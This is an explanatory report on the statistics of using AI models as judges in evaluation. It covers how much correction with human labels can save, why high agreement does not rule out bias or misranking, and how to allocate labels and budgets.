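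A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of a label by at most 4, and the actual factor can be well below that. For a model scoring 0.90 and a pass/fail judge that makes half as many mistakes, the factor is 2.7 if all the judge's mistakes are wrongful fails and 2.1 if they are evenly split between wrongful fails and wrongful passes. For 100 labels to be worth 1,000, the judge must make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model, and for the model scoring 0.90, about a tenth as many if they are all wrongful fails.

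The ratio is also small when the evaluated model is weak, which is why strong judges could save more than half of the labels for Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues point out that companies often deploy weaker models to save money and still need to evaluate them. But a weak model doesn't guarantee a large saving. In the running example, the judge makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the model, so the bound is 4.4, while the actual factor is 1.6.

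#### Choosing which outputs people label

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample of all outputs, but an evaluator can do better by choosing which outputs to label. In the earlier example, the judge's only mistakes are 10 correct outputs that it fails, so all the outputs it passes are correct. An evaluator who knew this could use all 100 labels on the 20% that the judge fails. The standard error would be 0.20 × √(0.25/100) = 0.01, the same as from labeling 900 random outputs.

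The evaluator would have to be sure that the passes are correct, though. If 1% of them were incorrect, the score would be 0.8 percentage points too high, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the 100 labels. Uneven sampling also would not help in the running example, where people would pass 82% of the outputs that the judge passes and 18% of those it fails. The two groups are almost equally uncertain, so there is no reason to label one more heavily than the other.

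A safer design is to sort the outputs into groups by judge score, have people label the same share of each group, and weight each group's average by the group's size. With a pass/fail judge, this gives about the same precision as PPI with the best weight, because both methods remove the variation that the judge's scores explain. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this design in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. In their main tests on the preference data, they sorted the items into ten groups by score and had people label a quarter of the items. Adding a PPI-style correction then lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

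Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to groups where human judgments were expected to vary most. This reduced the error in some datasets and increased it in others, because the judge was sometimes confident about groups in which human judgments varied widely. Cautiously adjusting the allocation with a pilot sample reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight settings with preference data. With this adjustment, the usual 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time.

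*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a similar method that uses a surrogate model to decide which items to label. On one benchmark, this method matched the accuracy of an estimate from 200 randomly chosen labels with only 144, or 28% fewer labels.

Much larger savings are possible when many earlier models have answered the same questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses those results to predict which questions a new model will get right. The method then queries the model mainly on questions whose outcome is uncertain or would improve the predictions, and corrects for the uneven sampling. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and it matched the precision of uniform random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. This doesn't contradict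 the theorem, because the sampling isn't uniform and the extra information comes from past results, not from an AI judge. The method measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions and would not help with a new benchmark that has no past results.

Dorner and colleagues tested whether a judge could exceed the limit in individual subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. They calculated a saving factor for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B models, no subject had a factor above 2. The factor exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did.

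#### Accepting some bias

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods that start with no knowledge of the judge's error rates, so it doesn't apply to an evaluator who reuses error rates from other models. In the earlier example with ten models, pooling 2,000 labels gave each model's score the precision of about 940 labels instead of 200. Raw scores can be even better for ranking. But both approaches rely on the judge erring in the same way on different models. Dorner and colleagues reject that assumption as a general rule and show that raw scores can put strong models in the wrong order.

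In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues suggested that researchers might give up on measuring absolute scores and look instead for methods that rank systems reliably.

### What a smaller labelling bill is worth

One reply is that halving a labelling bill is worthwhile. Dorner and colleagues accept that doubling the effective sample size can be useful, but they object to the hope that judges will largely replace expert labellers, because the number of labels needed stays in the same order of magnitude. Kim argues that a judge reduces the number of human reviews needed even when its correlation with human judgements is modest.

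Whether it is worthwhile to use a judge to reduce the number of human labels depends mostly on the price of a label. At the lawyers' rate, 4,100 labels would cost $65,000. A saving factor of 2 would cut that by more than $32,000, and a factor of 1.25 would cut it by about $13,000. Having a judge grade 10,000 long reports would cost about $2,700 at *DRBench Pro*'s price, which is less than either saving. With crowdworkers at 8 cents a label, all 4,100 labels would cost about $330, and saving half of that would hardly pay for an hour of writing and testing the judge's instructions. In small expert studies, the saving can also be too small to cover this work. With 200 lawyers' labels, a factor of 1.25 saves 40 labels, or $640.

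An evaluator who counts on the saving also takes a risk. Suppose a pilot study suggests that ρ² is 0.5, so the evaluator buys 100 labels to get the precision of 200. If ρ² is really 0.2, those labels give the precision of only 125. Kim warns that pilots can overestimate ρ² because they are small or their items are not typical of the full test. An evaluator who buys 200 labels doesn't depend on that estimate.

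Buying more labels requires people who can grade the outputs, and they are getting harder to find for the strongest models. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, researchers are running out of ways to test models as their abilities exceed those of human evaluators. The limit on AI judges is therefore strictest for the models that are also the most expensive to label, where cutting the labeling cost by even a fifth could save thousands of dollars per model.

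## Whether high agreement with humans makes raw scores safe

A judge's agreement with people limits how biased it can be, but for models of similar quality the limit is too loose to show which is better. Even so, the usual argument for trusting raw judge scores is that the judge agrees with people on a small labelled sample.

### How much bias a given agreement allows

If a judge agrees with people on a share r of a model's outputs, it makes mistakes on the remaining 1 − r. The bias is largest when all these mistakes go the same way:

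−(1 − r) ≤ judge bias ≤ 1 − r.

In the running example r is 0.82, so agreement alone would allow any bias between −0.18 and +0.18. The actual bias is 0.06. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's bias can reach the upper limit whenever the model's true score is no higher than r, and the lower limit whenever the true score is at least 1 − r.

The judge may be too generous to one model and too harsh on another. With the same agreement on both, the raw gap between them can therefore be wrong by as much as 2(1 − r):

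| Agreement on each model | Largest possible bias | Largest possible error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 40 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 2 points |

GPT-4 became a popular judge in 2023 because it agreed with humans 85% of the time, but that level of agreement still allows an error of 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% on every model to guarantee the correct ranking without further assumptions.

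This is a worst case. A judge's wrong passes and wrong fails usually cancel to some extent, but sometimes they hardly do. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o graded its own answers to questions about Korean law against official answers, and two of the researchers graded them too. The judge agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of answers, wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%. Its score was therefore 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human labels. That bias of 9.9 points is close to the maximum of 11.7 points possible at this level of agreement.

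The judge was stricter than people. For example, it failed answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A second model with the same true score but more detailed answers might avoid this penalty and appear up to ten points better.

### What the usual measures leave out

Cohen's kappa adjusts plain agreement for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

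In the running example, the judge passes 66% of outputs and people pass 60%. Two graders who passed outputs at random at these rates would agree on 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 53.2% of them. The observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.532)/(1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. The usual convention calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and anything higher "almost perfect". This judge's agreement with people is therefore substantial, although its bias of 0.06 is twice the gap between the two models in the example. For the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, kappa works out at about 0.74.

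Like plain agreement, kappa combines wrongful passes and wrongful fails into one number. For rating scales, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a miss of two points four times as much as a miss of one. Another choice is the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between graders with differences between items. Both measures fall only slightly when a judge rates everything too high. If its ratings are 0.3 standard deviations too high but otherwise perfect, weighted kappa is still 0.96.

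Such a shift doesn't change ordinary correlation or Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the average of 16 experts on a five-point scale. On one rated quality, the rank correlation was 0.70, but the judge's average rating was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59.

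Two recent benchmarks compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, as was done for GPT-4 in 2023. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour by AI models, reports that its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71) and that pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), κ was 0.79 to 0.81 between judges and people and 0.80 between two people.

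Such results suggest that a judge makes about as many mistakes as a person, but they don't show that its mistakes cancel out as well. If two people disagree on 11% of outputs, each may be too strict about as often as too lenient, while a judge that disagrees with them equally often could be too strict in nearly all of those disagreements.

The comparison with people can also be unfair. The managerial study correlated the judge's ratings with the average of the 16 experts' ratings, but correlated each expert's ratings only with those of other individual experts. An average is less noisy than one expert's ratings, so it is easier to match. If any two experts correlate at 0.5, each would correlate at about 0.69 with the average of 16 others, so a judge at 0.69 would be no better than one expert. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three benchmarks on which judges often appeared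 to equal or surpass people. With a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three.

### Judges that put models in the wrong order

Dorner and colleagues prove that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in exactly the reverse of their true order. This happens in the case described earlier, where the judge marks yes/no answers against its own and every model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. If the judge's own answers are right 80% of the time, it passes a model's answers to those questions and also all of the model's errors, which it shares:

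expected raw score = 0.80 + (1 − θ).

| True score θ | Expected raw score | Agreement between judge and answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 80% |

The judge counts each improvement as a mistake, which lowers the score. Agreement is the same for all three models, so it cannot be used to detect this error.

Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU and models from 2024. They simulated better models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. They then used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, as the answer key, and the resulting ranking was far from the true one. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, judged the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. This changed their order a great deal but didn't fully reverse it.

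As in their other MMLU tests, the judge answered the questions itself, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current judge would misrank models. But they do show that an accuracy of around 80% does not prevent misranking.

A judge with low agreement can still rank models well. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. With four options, such a judge marks 60% of correct answers and about 13% of incorrect ones as correct. The difference between these rates, J, is about 0.47 for every model, so the measured gaps between models are about half the true gaps but keep their sign. A judge can distort the ranking when its mistakes depend on the model, and agreement does not measure that dependence.

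### Why false positives can rise with agreement

Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with the same true average, using pass/fail grades, scores between 0 and 1, and five-point ratings. The simulated judge favoured one group over another, and the random noise in its scores ranged from almost none to so much that the judge was barely better than guessing. Because the true averages were equal, any statistically significant difference in the raw scores was a false positive.

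On five-point ratings, the false positive rate was highest when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the correlation with human scores rose. It stayed at 5% throughout for judges with noise but no bias, so bias caused the extra false positives.

The explanation is statistical power. A test on raw scores can't tell a difference in quality from a difference in bias, and it detects either one more easily when there is less noise. Suppose the judge favours one group by b standard deviations of the human scores, and there are k items in each group. On continuous scores, the false gap, measured in standard errors, is on average

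b × √(k/2) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores within a group. If b is 0.30 and k is 200, this comes to 3ρ:

| Correlation ρ | False gap in standard errors | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 0.80 | 2.4 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 81% |

The noisy judge produces few false positives because it rarely detects any difference, real or spurious. The formula also shows that a small bias becomes more dangerous when cheap grades allow larger samples. At a correlation of 0.95, a bias of only 0.03 standard deviations produces about 6% false positives with 200 items per group, which is almost harmless, but about 52% with 10,000 items per group.

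On rating scales, the risk falls again at the highest levels of agreement because of rounding. A bias of 0.30 standard deviations is about a third of a point on Arawjo's five-point scale. If the human rating is 3, a judge with no noise would round 3.34 back to 3 and match it exactly. A little noise pushes some ratings over the rounding threshold, more often upward than downward, so the bias reappears. On a seven-point scale, half a point is a smaller share of the spread in ratings, and the risk peaks at higher agreement, between 0.92 and 0.95.

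Pass/fail grades are different, because a pass/fail judge can't be biased without making mistakes. A higher kappa means fewer mistakes and so less room for bias, and Arawjo found that it lowers the risk. But a kappa of 0.81, which counts as almost perfect, still came with about 37% false positives in one set of simulations. A rate that high is plausible, as a simple example shows. If half of each model's outputs are correct, a kappa of 0.81 means the judge is wrong on 9.5% of them. If its mistakes on one model are all wrongful passes, and its mistakes on the other are split evenly between wrongful passes and wrongful fails, a test with 200 outputs per model will show a false difference about 48% of the time.

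### A false finding about student essays

Arawjo also tested real AI judges on 860 essays by American students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had scored them from 1 to 5. Their average scores by topic ranged from 3.06 to 3.15. These differences were not significant (p = 0.47), since chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 47% of the time.

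An imaginary researcher starts with no human scores and uses AI judges to find out whether writing quality differs by topic. Following common advice, the researcher has six models from six companies grade every essay and averages their scores to reduce noise. Two people then grade 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing each essay's topic. Weighted kappa between the judges' average and the human scores is 0.66, which is labeled "substantial" agreement.

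The raw judge scores differ significantly between topics, with a p-value of 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics also differ significantly, and essays on distance learning score 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. The human scores show none of these differences. The judges scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the human raters did, and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. PPI with the 120 human labels raises the p-value to 0.31, so the false difference between topics is no longer significant.

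To see whether the researcher was unlucky, Arawjo repeated the check with 300 random samples of labelled essays. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judges would usually have seemed trustworthy. The test on raw scores doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same wrong result every time. The corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of the samples.

Averaging six judges did not help, because it reduces their separate errors but not a bias they share. By the formula above, less noise even makes a shared bias easier to detect. Several of the six were small, cheap models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger judges might have smaller biases.

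### Whether the simulated biases are realistic

The simulations used differences in bias of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 standard deviations, which Arawjo calls mild, moderate and severe. The averages that Arawjo reports for real judges make a rough comparison possible:

| Data | Average human score | Average judge score | Bias in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 0 or 1 | 0.514 | 0.521 | +0.01 |
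| Translations, 0 to 100 | 73.97 | 72.48 | −0.06 |
| Privacy ratings, 1 to 5 | 2.40 | 2.57 | +0.20 |
| App Store reviews, 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 2.84 | −0.24 |
| Decisions to accept conference papers, 0 or 1 | 0.283 | 0.503 | +0.49 |

Biases as large as the simulated ones are therefore common. But these are overall biases, which cancel when two groups are compared, unless they differ between the groups.

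Arawjo's main test with real judge scores doesn't settle this either. It compared groups of the same items but scored each group with a different judge, so any difference between the judges became a false difference between the groups. Raw scores gave false positives 57% to 97% of the time, depending on the statistical test. These figures are a worst case, because evaluators normally use one judge for all models. In the simulations, which mixed cases with and without bias, the false positive rate averaged 15% to 17%, about three times the intended rate.

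### Wrong conclusions from model-labelled data

Social science offers better evidence, because researchers there often use one model to label all their texts and then compare groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected texts and human labels for 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They had 18 language models relabel the texts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both sets of labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

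The models' labels showed a significant difference between two groups in 26% (GPT-4o) to 33% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Random labels gave false positives in only 8% of cases, but they missed 93% of the differences that the human labels showed, while GPT-4o missed 32%. In the simulations too, a good but biased labeller often produces a false finding, whereas one with no information rarely does.

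Labels from more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions overall, but on one task, labels that scored 93% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between how much human annotators agreed with each other on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

An agreement check is even weaker protection against someone who wants a particular result. A researcher who chose among the seven best models and a handful of prompts could have produced a false positive for about 70% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. An evaluator can do the same by rewording a judge's instructions until the preferred model wins.

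These rates probably overstate the harm from bias. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from the human labels as the truth. If the p-value was 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's labels, they counted a false positive, although chance could easily cause that difference. False positives reached almost 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but they were still common far from it, which random error alone would not explain. Just over half of the comparisons split texts by whether they contained a keyword, such as "economy", and a model may react to the keyword itself. GPT-4o, among the strongest models tested, is now well behind the best judges.

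In the same study, using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the false positive rate to about 10%. Methods that correct the models' labels reduced it to the intended level, but they missed more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points.

### When raw scores are enough

When two models are far apart, raw judge scores can be enough to rank them, so Arawjo's conclusion that researchers should never trust statistics based only on uncorrected judge scores is too strict. If the raw gap between the models is larger than the sum of the judge's disagreement rates with humans on each model, bias can't have reversed their order. With 90% agreement on each model, a raw gap of more than 20 points is safe, apart from random error.

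The agreement rates are estimates. A judge that agrees with people on all of 30 labelled outputs could still disagree with them on nearly 10% of all outputs. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 200 labelled outputs, the true rate could be as low as 86%, and the safe gap between two models' raw scores grows to about 28 points. A weak model and a leading one can differ by that much, but successive versions of a product rarely will.

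The same reasoning applies to a launch threshold. If a model's raw score is 0.90 and the judge agrees with people on 88% of its outputs, its true score is at least 0.78, so a company that requires 0.65 can launch the model without correcting the score.

For closer comparisons, the evaluator has to know the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough data, raw scores rank models correctly if the bias on every model is less than half the smallest true gap between any two. For models at least 4 points apart, that means a bias under 2 points on each. Agreement above 98% on every model would guarantee this.

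When agreement is lower, people have to label enough outputs to measure how much wrongful passes and wrongful fails cancel out. For the judge in the running example, measuring the bias to within 2 points takes about 1,700 human labels per model. The evaluator can then use the same labels to correct the score.

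## How many human labels correction saves in practice

In published tests on real data, adding a judge's grades to 100 human labels has usually given estimates as precise as 110 to 160 human labels would give alone. Boyeau and colleagues measured the gain on images, proteins and chatbots, and Gao and colleagues measured it on translations. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured it on product searches.

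| Source | Data | Judge | Evaluated models | Human labels | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyeau and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Each model's own confidence | 5 image classifiers | Small random samples | About 150 |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Protein mutations | VESPA, a protein model | 7 other protein models | 500 in one test | About 150 |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Chatbot Arena votes | GPT-4o-mini | 20 chat models | 200 in one test | 120 to 125 |
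| Gao and colleagues | Six translation data sets | The best automatic metric on each | 11 to 17 systems on each | 1,098 to 1,955 per system | 110 to 123 |
| Divekar | Shopping searches | Claude 3 Sonnet | A search ranking | 30 queries | About 162 |

These gains are between the 8% to 15% that Chaganty and colleagues reported in 2018 and the doubling that Dorner and colleagues give as the upper limit for strong models.

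The two largest gains in Boyeau and colleagues' tests did not involve an AI judge in the usual sense. On ImageNet, a classifier's confidence in its own answer replaced the judge's grade. In the protein test, laboratory measurements replaced human labels, and VESPA predicted those measurements. Even a mediocre predictor made 100 measurements as informative as about 110 without it.

On Chatbot Arena, the gain was 20% to 35%, depending on which language model was the judge. Each contest has only one visitor's vote, and visitors differ in taste, so even an excellent judge would have a ρ² well below 1.

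A modest gain in precision can still greatly improve a ranking, because slightly narrower intervals can separate many pairs of models that would otherwise count as tied. In the protein test, with 1,000 measurements, Boyeau and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in how well the estimated ranking matched the true one.

### Search rankings

Evaluators often score a search engine by its precision at 4, the share of the first four results that are relevant. People label individual results, but the score is calculated for the whole query, so Divekar had to adapt PPI. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant. The method then sums over the 16 possible combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, which for this score gives the same result as averaging the four probabilities.

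On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, which would have taken about 48 labelled queries without the model's grades. Using the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku instead gave 3.86, equivalent to about 40 labelled queries.

Sonnet's grades cost $946, or about $51 for each extra human label they were worth. But Divekar found that grading 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error as grading 60,000. At the same price per query, grading 3,000 would have cost about $47, or about $2.60 per extra label.

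Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge grades. The raw judge scores could not separate the versions. The corrected ranking matched the result of a live test on customers, though a random ranking of three versions would be right one time in six.

### Comparing two good models

Gao and colleagues measured the savings in human labels when comparing two systems. For each pair of systems, they correlated the differences in human scores with the differences in metric scores across items, squared the correlation, and averaged the result over all pairs. They call this average the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.15 means an evaluator needs about 15% fewer labels for the same precision.

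The ratio was checked by resampling the data to find how many labels a test needed for 80% power, with and without each metric. The number of labels saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99.

The next table shows the savings from the best metric and from BLEU, the old word-matching metric. The last column, calculated from their variance estimates, shows the saving from having people score both systems on the same items instead of different ones.

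| Translation data | Best metric | BLEU | Same items for both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 36% |

In five of the six data sets, using the same items saved more labels than the best metric did. It also costs nothing, so an evaluator should do it before paying for a judge.

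Most of these metrics are small models trained to score translations. GEMBA, which prompts a large language model and so is closer to an AI judge, saved only 6% to 9% of human labels on the three later data sets. On Czech to Ukrainian it saved less than chrF, a formula that counts shared sequences of characters. GEMBA's raw 95% intervals on that data set contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

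A judge can rank systems very well and still save few labels. On Japanese to English, GEMBA's average scores for the 17 systems had a correlation of 0.985 with the human averages, the fourth highest among 35 metrics, but it ranked sixteenth in labels saved, at 6.2%. Averaging over about 1,100 translations cancels most of a judge's random mistakes, so the averages can be accurate even when the individual grades, which PPI depends on, are not.

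As in the running example, metrics track differences between systems less well than the quality of single outputs. Across the six data sets, the metrics' average correlation with human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single outputs and 0.17 to 0.25 for differences.

For example, suppose two good models answer the same 1,000 items, graded pass/fail. People would pass both answers on 920 items, only model A's on 30, only model B's on 20, and neither on 30, so the true scores are 0.95 for A and 0.94 for B. The judge is wrong on a random 5% of each model's outputs, so it agrees with people 95% of the time.

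The models truly differ on 50 of the 1,000 items, and the judge grades both answers correctly on about 45 of those. On about 90 of the other 950, it misgrades exactly one answer, which creates a false difference. False differences therefore outnumber correctly detected ones by about two to one. For either model's own score, ρ² is 0.45 to 0.49, so 100 labels with correction give the same precision as 180 to 200 without it. For the difference between the models, ρ² is 0.30, and 100 labels with correction are equivalent to about 140 without it.

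The problem gets worse as the models become more alike, because real differences between them become rarer but the judge's mistakes do not. It is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers.

### How good a judge has to be

Arawjo simulated corrected tests with 1,000 judged items to find out when a judge is worth using. The simulations covered pass/fail grades, rating scales and continuous scores.

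| ρ² | Simulated gain in effective sample size | Gain with unlimited judge grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | As little as 1.06 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.57 times on average, at least 1.36 | 1.67 times |
| 0.6 | About 2.3 times | 2.5 times |

These results are the basis for Arawjo's thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2, which correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43.

All the gains in the first table imply a ρ² below 0.4. The search result comes closest at 0.38, ImageNet implies 0.33, and the best translation metrics reach only 0.09 to 0.19. But Arawjo's thresholds don't account for prices, and a judge with a ρ² of 0.2 can still pay for itself when human labels are expensive.

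Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Studies published in 2026 rarely report ρ², but their error rates, some of them given in earlier sections, are enough to calculate it or set a limit on it:

| Task | Judge | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two reviewers made the same criticism, when 20% of pairs match | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | About 340 |
| The same task, when 2% of pairs match | GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | About 140 |
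| Grading answers on Korean law against official answers | GPT-4o | 0.57 | About 230 |
| Choosing the better answer in Chatbot Arena contests | Claude Opus 4.6 | Just under 0.5 | Just under 200 |
| Monitoring an agent that handles customer transactions | The judge in *Catching One in Five* | At most 0.2 | At most 125 |

The judges with the highest ρ² had the easier task of comparing two texts. GPT-5.4's result also depends on how common matches are among the outputs. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both rows, but when matches are rare, most of the matches it reports are false.

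Lee and colleagues' figure for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that newer judges could save more human labels on chat than the 20% to 35% that Boyeau and colleagues found. But GPT-5.2 gave no clear saving in Chen and colleagues' test on a few dozen Chatbot Arena votes.

A judge's ρ² can also vary within one study. Kim cites an experiment in which the agreement between experts and a language model (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathy in conversation. If kappa is roughly equal to the correlation, 100 expert labels would be worth 103 on the worst aspect and 384 on the best.

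When planning a study, an evaluator needs the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores within one model's outputs. A correlation pooled over many models is usually higher, because it also reflects the easy distinction between good and bad models. In Gao and colleagues' English-to-Chinese data, the metric CometKiwi correlated with human scores at 0.635 when all the systems were pooled, but at 0.396 on average within a system. An evaluator who relied on the pooled figure would expect to save 40% of the human labels when scoring one system, but would actually save about 16%.

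### Graded scores and repeated grading

Graded scores saved more labels than pass/fail verdicts in Dorner and colleagues' tests. To see how much more they can save, suppose a judge rates half of a model's outputs as clear passes, 30% as likely passes and 20% as fails. People would pass 90% of the clear passes, 55% of the likely passes and 10% of the fails.

If the judge reports only verdicts, the first two groups look the same, ρ² is 0.31, and 100 labels with correction give as much precision as 145 without it. If the evaluator replaces each grade with the pass rate for its group, ρ² rises to 0.41 and the equivalent number of labels rises to 169. Using the grades adds no expense, but the evaluator needs labelled data to estimate the pass rates.

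A judge may also give the same answer different scores on different runs. A simple remedy, described in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), is to request eight scores for each answer in one call and average them. This reduces the variance of the run-to-run noise to an eighth.

Averaging a judge's scores for the same answer cannot remove mistakes the judge repeats every time. Suppose the variance in true quality is 2, the variance of the judge's repeated mistakes is 1, and the variance of its run-to-run noise is also 1. With one score per answer, ρ² is 0.50, and 100 human labels with correction give the same precision as 200 without it. Averaging eight scores per answer raises ρ² to 0.64 and the equivalent number of labels to 278. With unlimited scores, that number would be 300.

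### Several judges

Different judges might make different mistakes, which would cancel in an average. How far they cancel depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. In the next table, each judge alone has a ρ² of 0.5:

| Number of judges | 100 labels are worth, if errors are unrelated | 100 labels are worth, if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 500 | 260 |
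| 32 | 3,300 | 294 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 300 |

Real AI judges share many of their errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 language models three sets of reasoning questions, including whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many people had answered each question, so the researchers could compare the models' mix of answers with the human mix.

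They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human mix as well as the panel did, and got 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 for the three sets. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Most of the benefit of a panel therefore comes from its first few members. The figures measure how well a panel reproduces human opinion on each question, so they are not multipliers for PPI.

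Choosing judges that err differently works better than adding more of the same kind. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, and the judges they replaced ranked between first and sixth. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. A measure of how varied their errors were, again expressed as a number of people, rose by between 25% and 56%. The most accurate judges made many of the same mistakes, so removing one lost little information.

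An evaluator needs human labels to discover which judges complement each other, and these must be separate from the calibration set.

### Choosing which outputs people label

In 2024, Fisch and colleagues combined PPI with stratified sampling, the grouping design described earlier. The correction can then give the judge more weight in groups where it is reliable.

If human labels vary equally in all groups, the best share of items to label in each group is proportional to √(1 − ρ²). The square root keeps the shares fairly similar, so for groups with a ρ² of 0.8 and 0.3, the second group's share is only about 1.9 times the first's. The gain over labeling equal shares is therefore small. Kim finds that it barely exceeds 2% when ρ² is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

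Dividing the labels badly between the groups can raise the number needed by far more than this. In Kim's earlier example, the best design needs 94 labels. A design that puts 150 labels in the group where the judge is reliable and 45 in the other needs 195 for the same precision.

An evaluator can go further and set a separate chance of labelling, π, for each item, with higher values where the judge seems less certain. The estimate becomes the average over all judged items of

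λG + (H − λG)/π for items that people label, and λG for the rest.

Dividing each correction by π, the item's chance of being selected for a human label, keeps the estimate unbiased. An item with a 5% chance is labeled, on average, in one of every 20 repetitions of the study, and its correction then counts 20 times. The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of item.

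Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs and is confident about 8,000 of them. It is wrong on 1% of the confident grades and 25% of the other 2,000. With plain PPI (λ = 1) and 200 labels on a random sample, the standard error is about 0.017. The best split of those 200 labels, about 89 on the confident grades and 111 on the uncertain ones, reduces the standard error to 0.013. A random sample would need about 360 labels to reach the same standard error.

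The gain depends on the judge rarely being wrong when it is confident. If the judge is wrong on 5% of the outputs it is confident about, the same design is no more precise than a random sample. The estimate is still unbiased, but each mistake people find among the confident grades counts as 90 outputs and moves the score by almost one percentage point. Liu and colleagues' mixed results with uneven sampling are consistent with this.

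The best sample also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) compared seven ways of choosing items and improved precision by up to 41% over random sampling. But the paper estimated the judge's agreement with people, and a sample that works well for that may give a poor estimate of the true score.

### Dividing a budget between judge and people

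A judge's grades cost money too, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many outputs the judge should grade. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) treats this as choosing an annotation policy, a rule for which items get the expensive grade. The saving depends on the cheap grader's overall error, how much the expensive grades vary, and how unevenly the cheap grader's errors are spread over the items. The evaluator can't know all of these in advance and has to estimate them.

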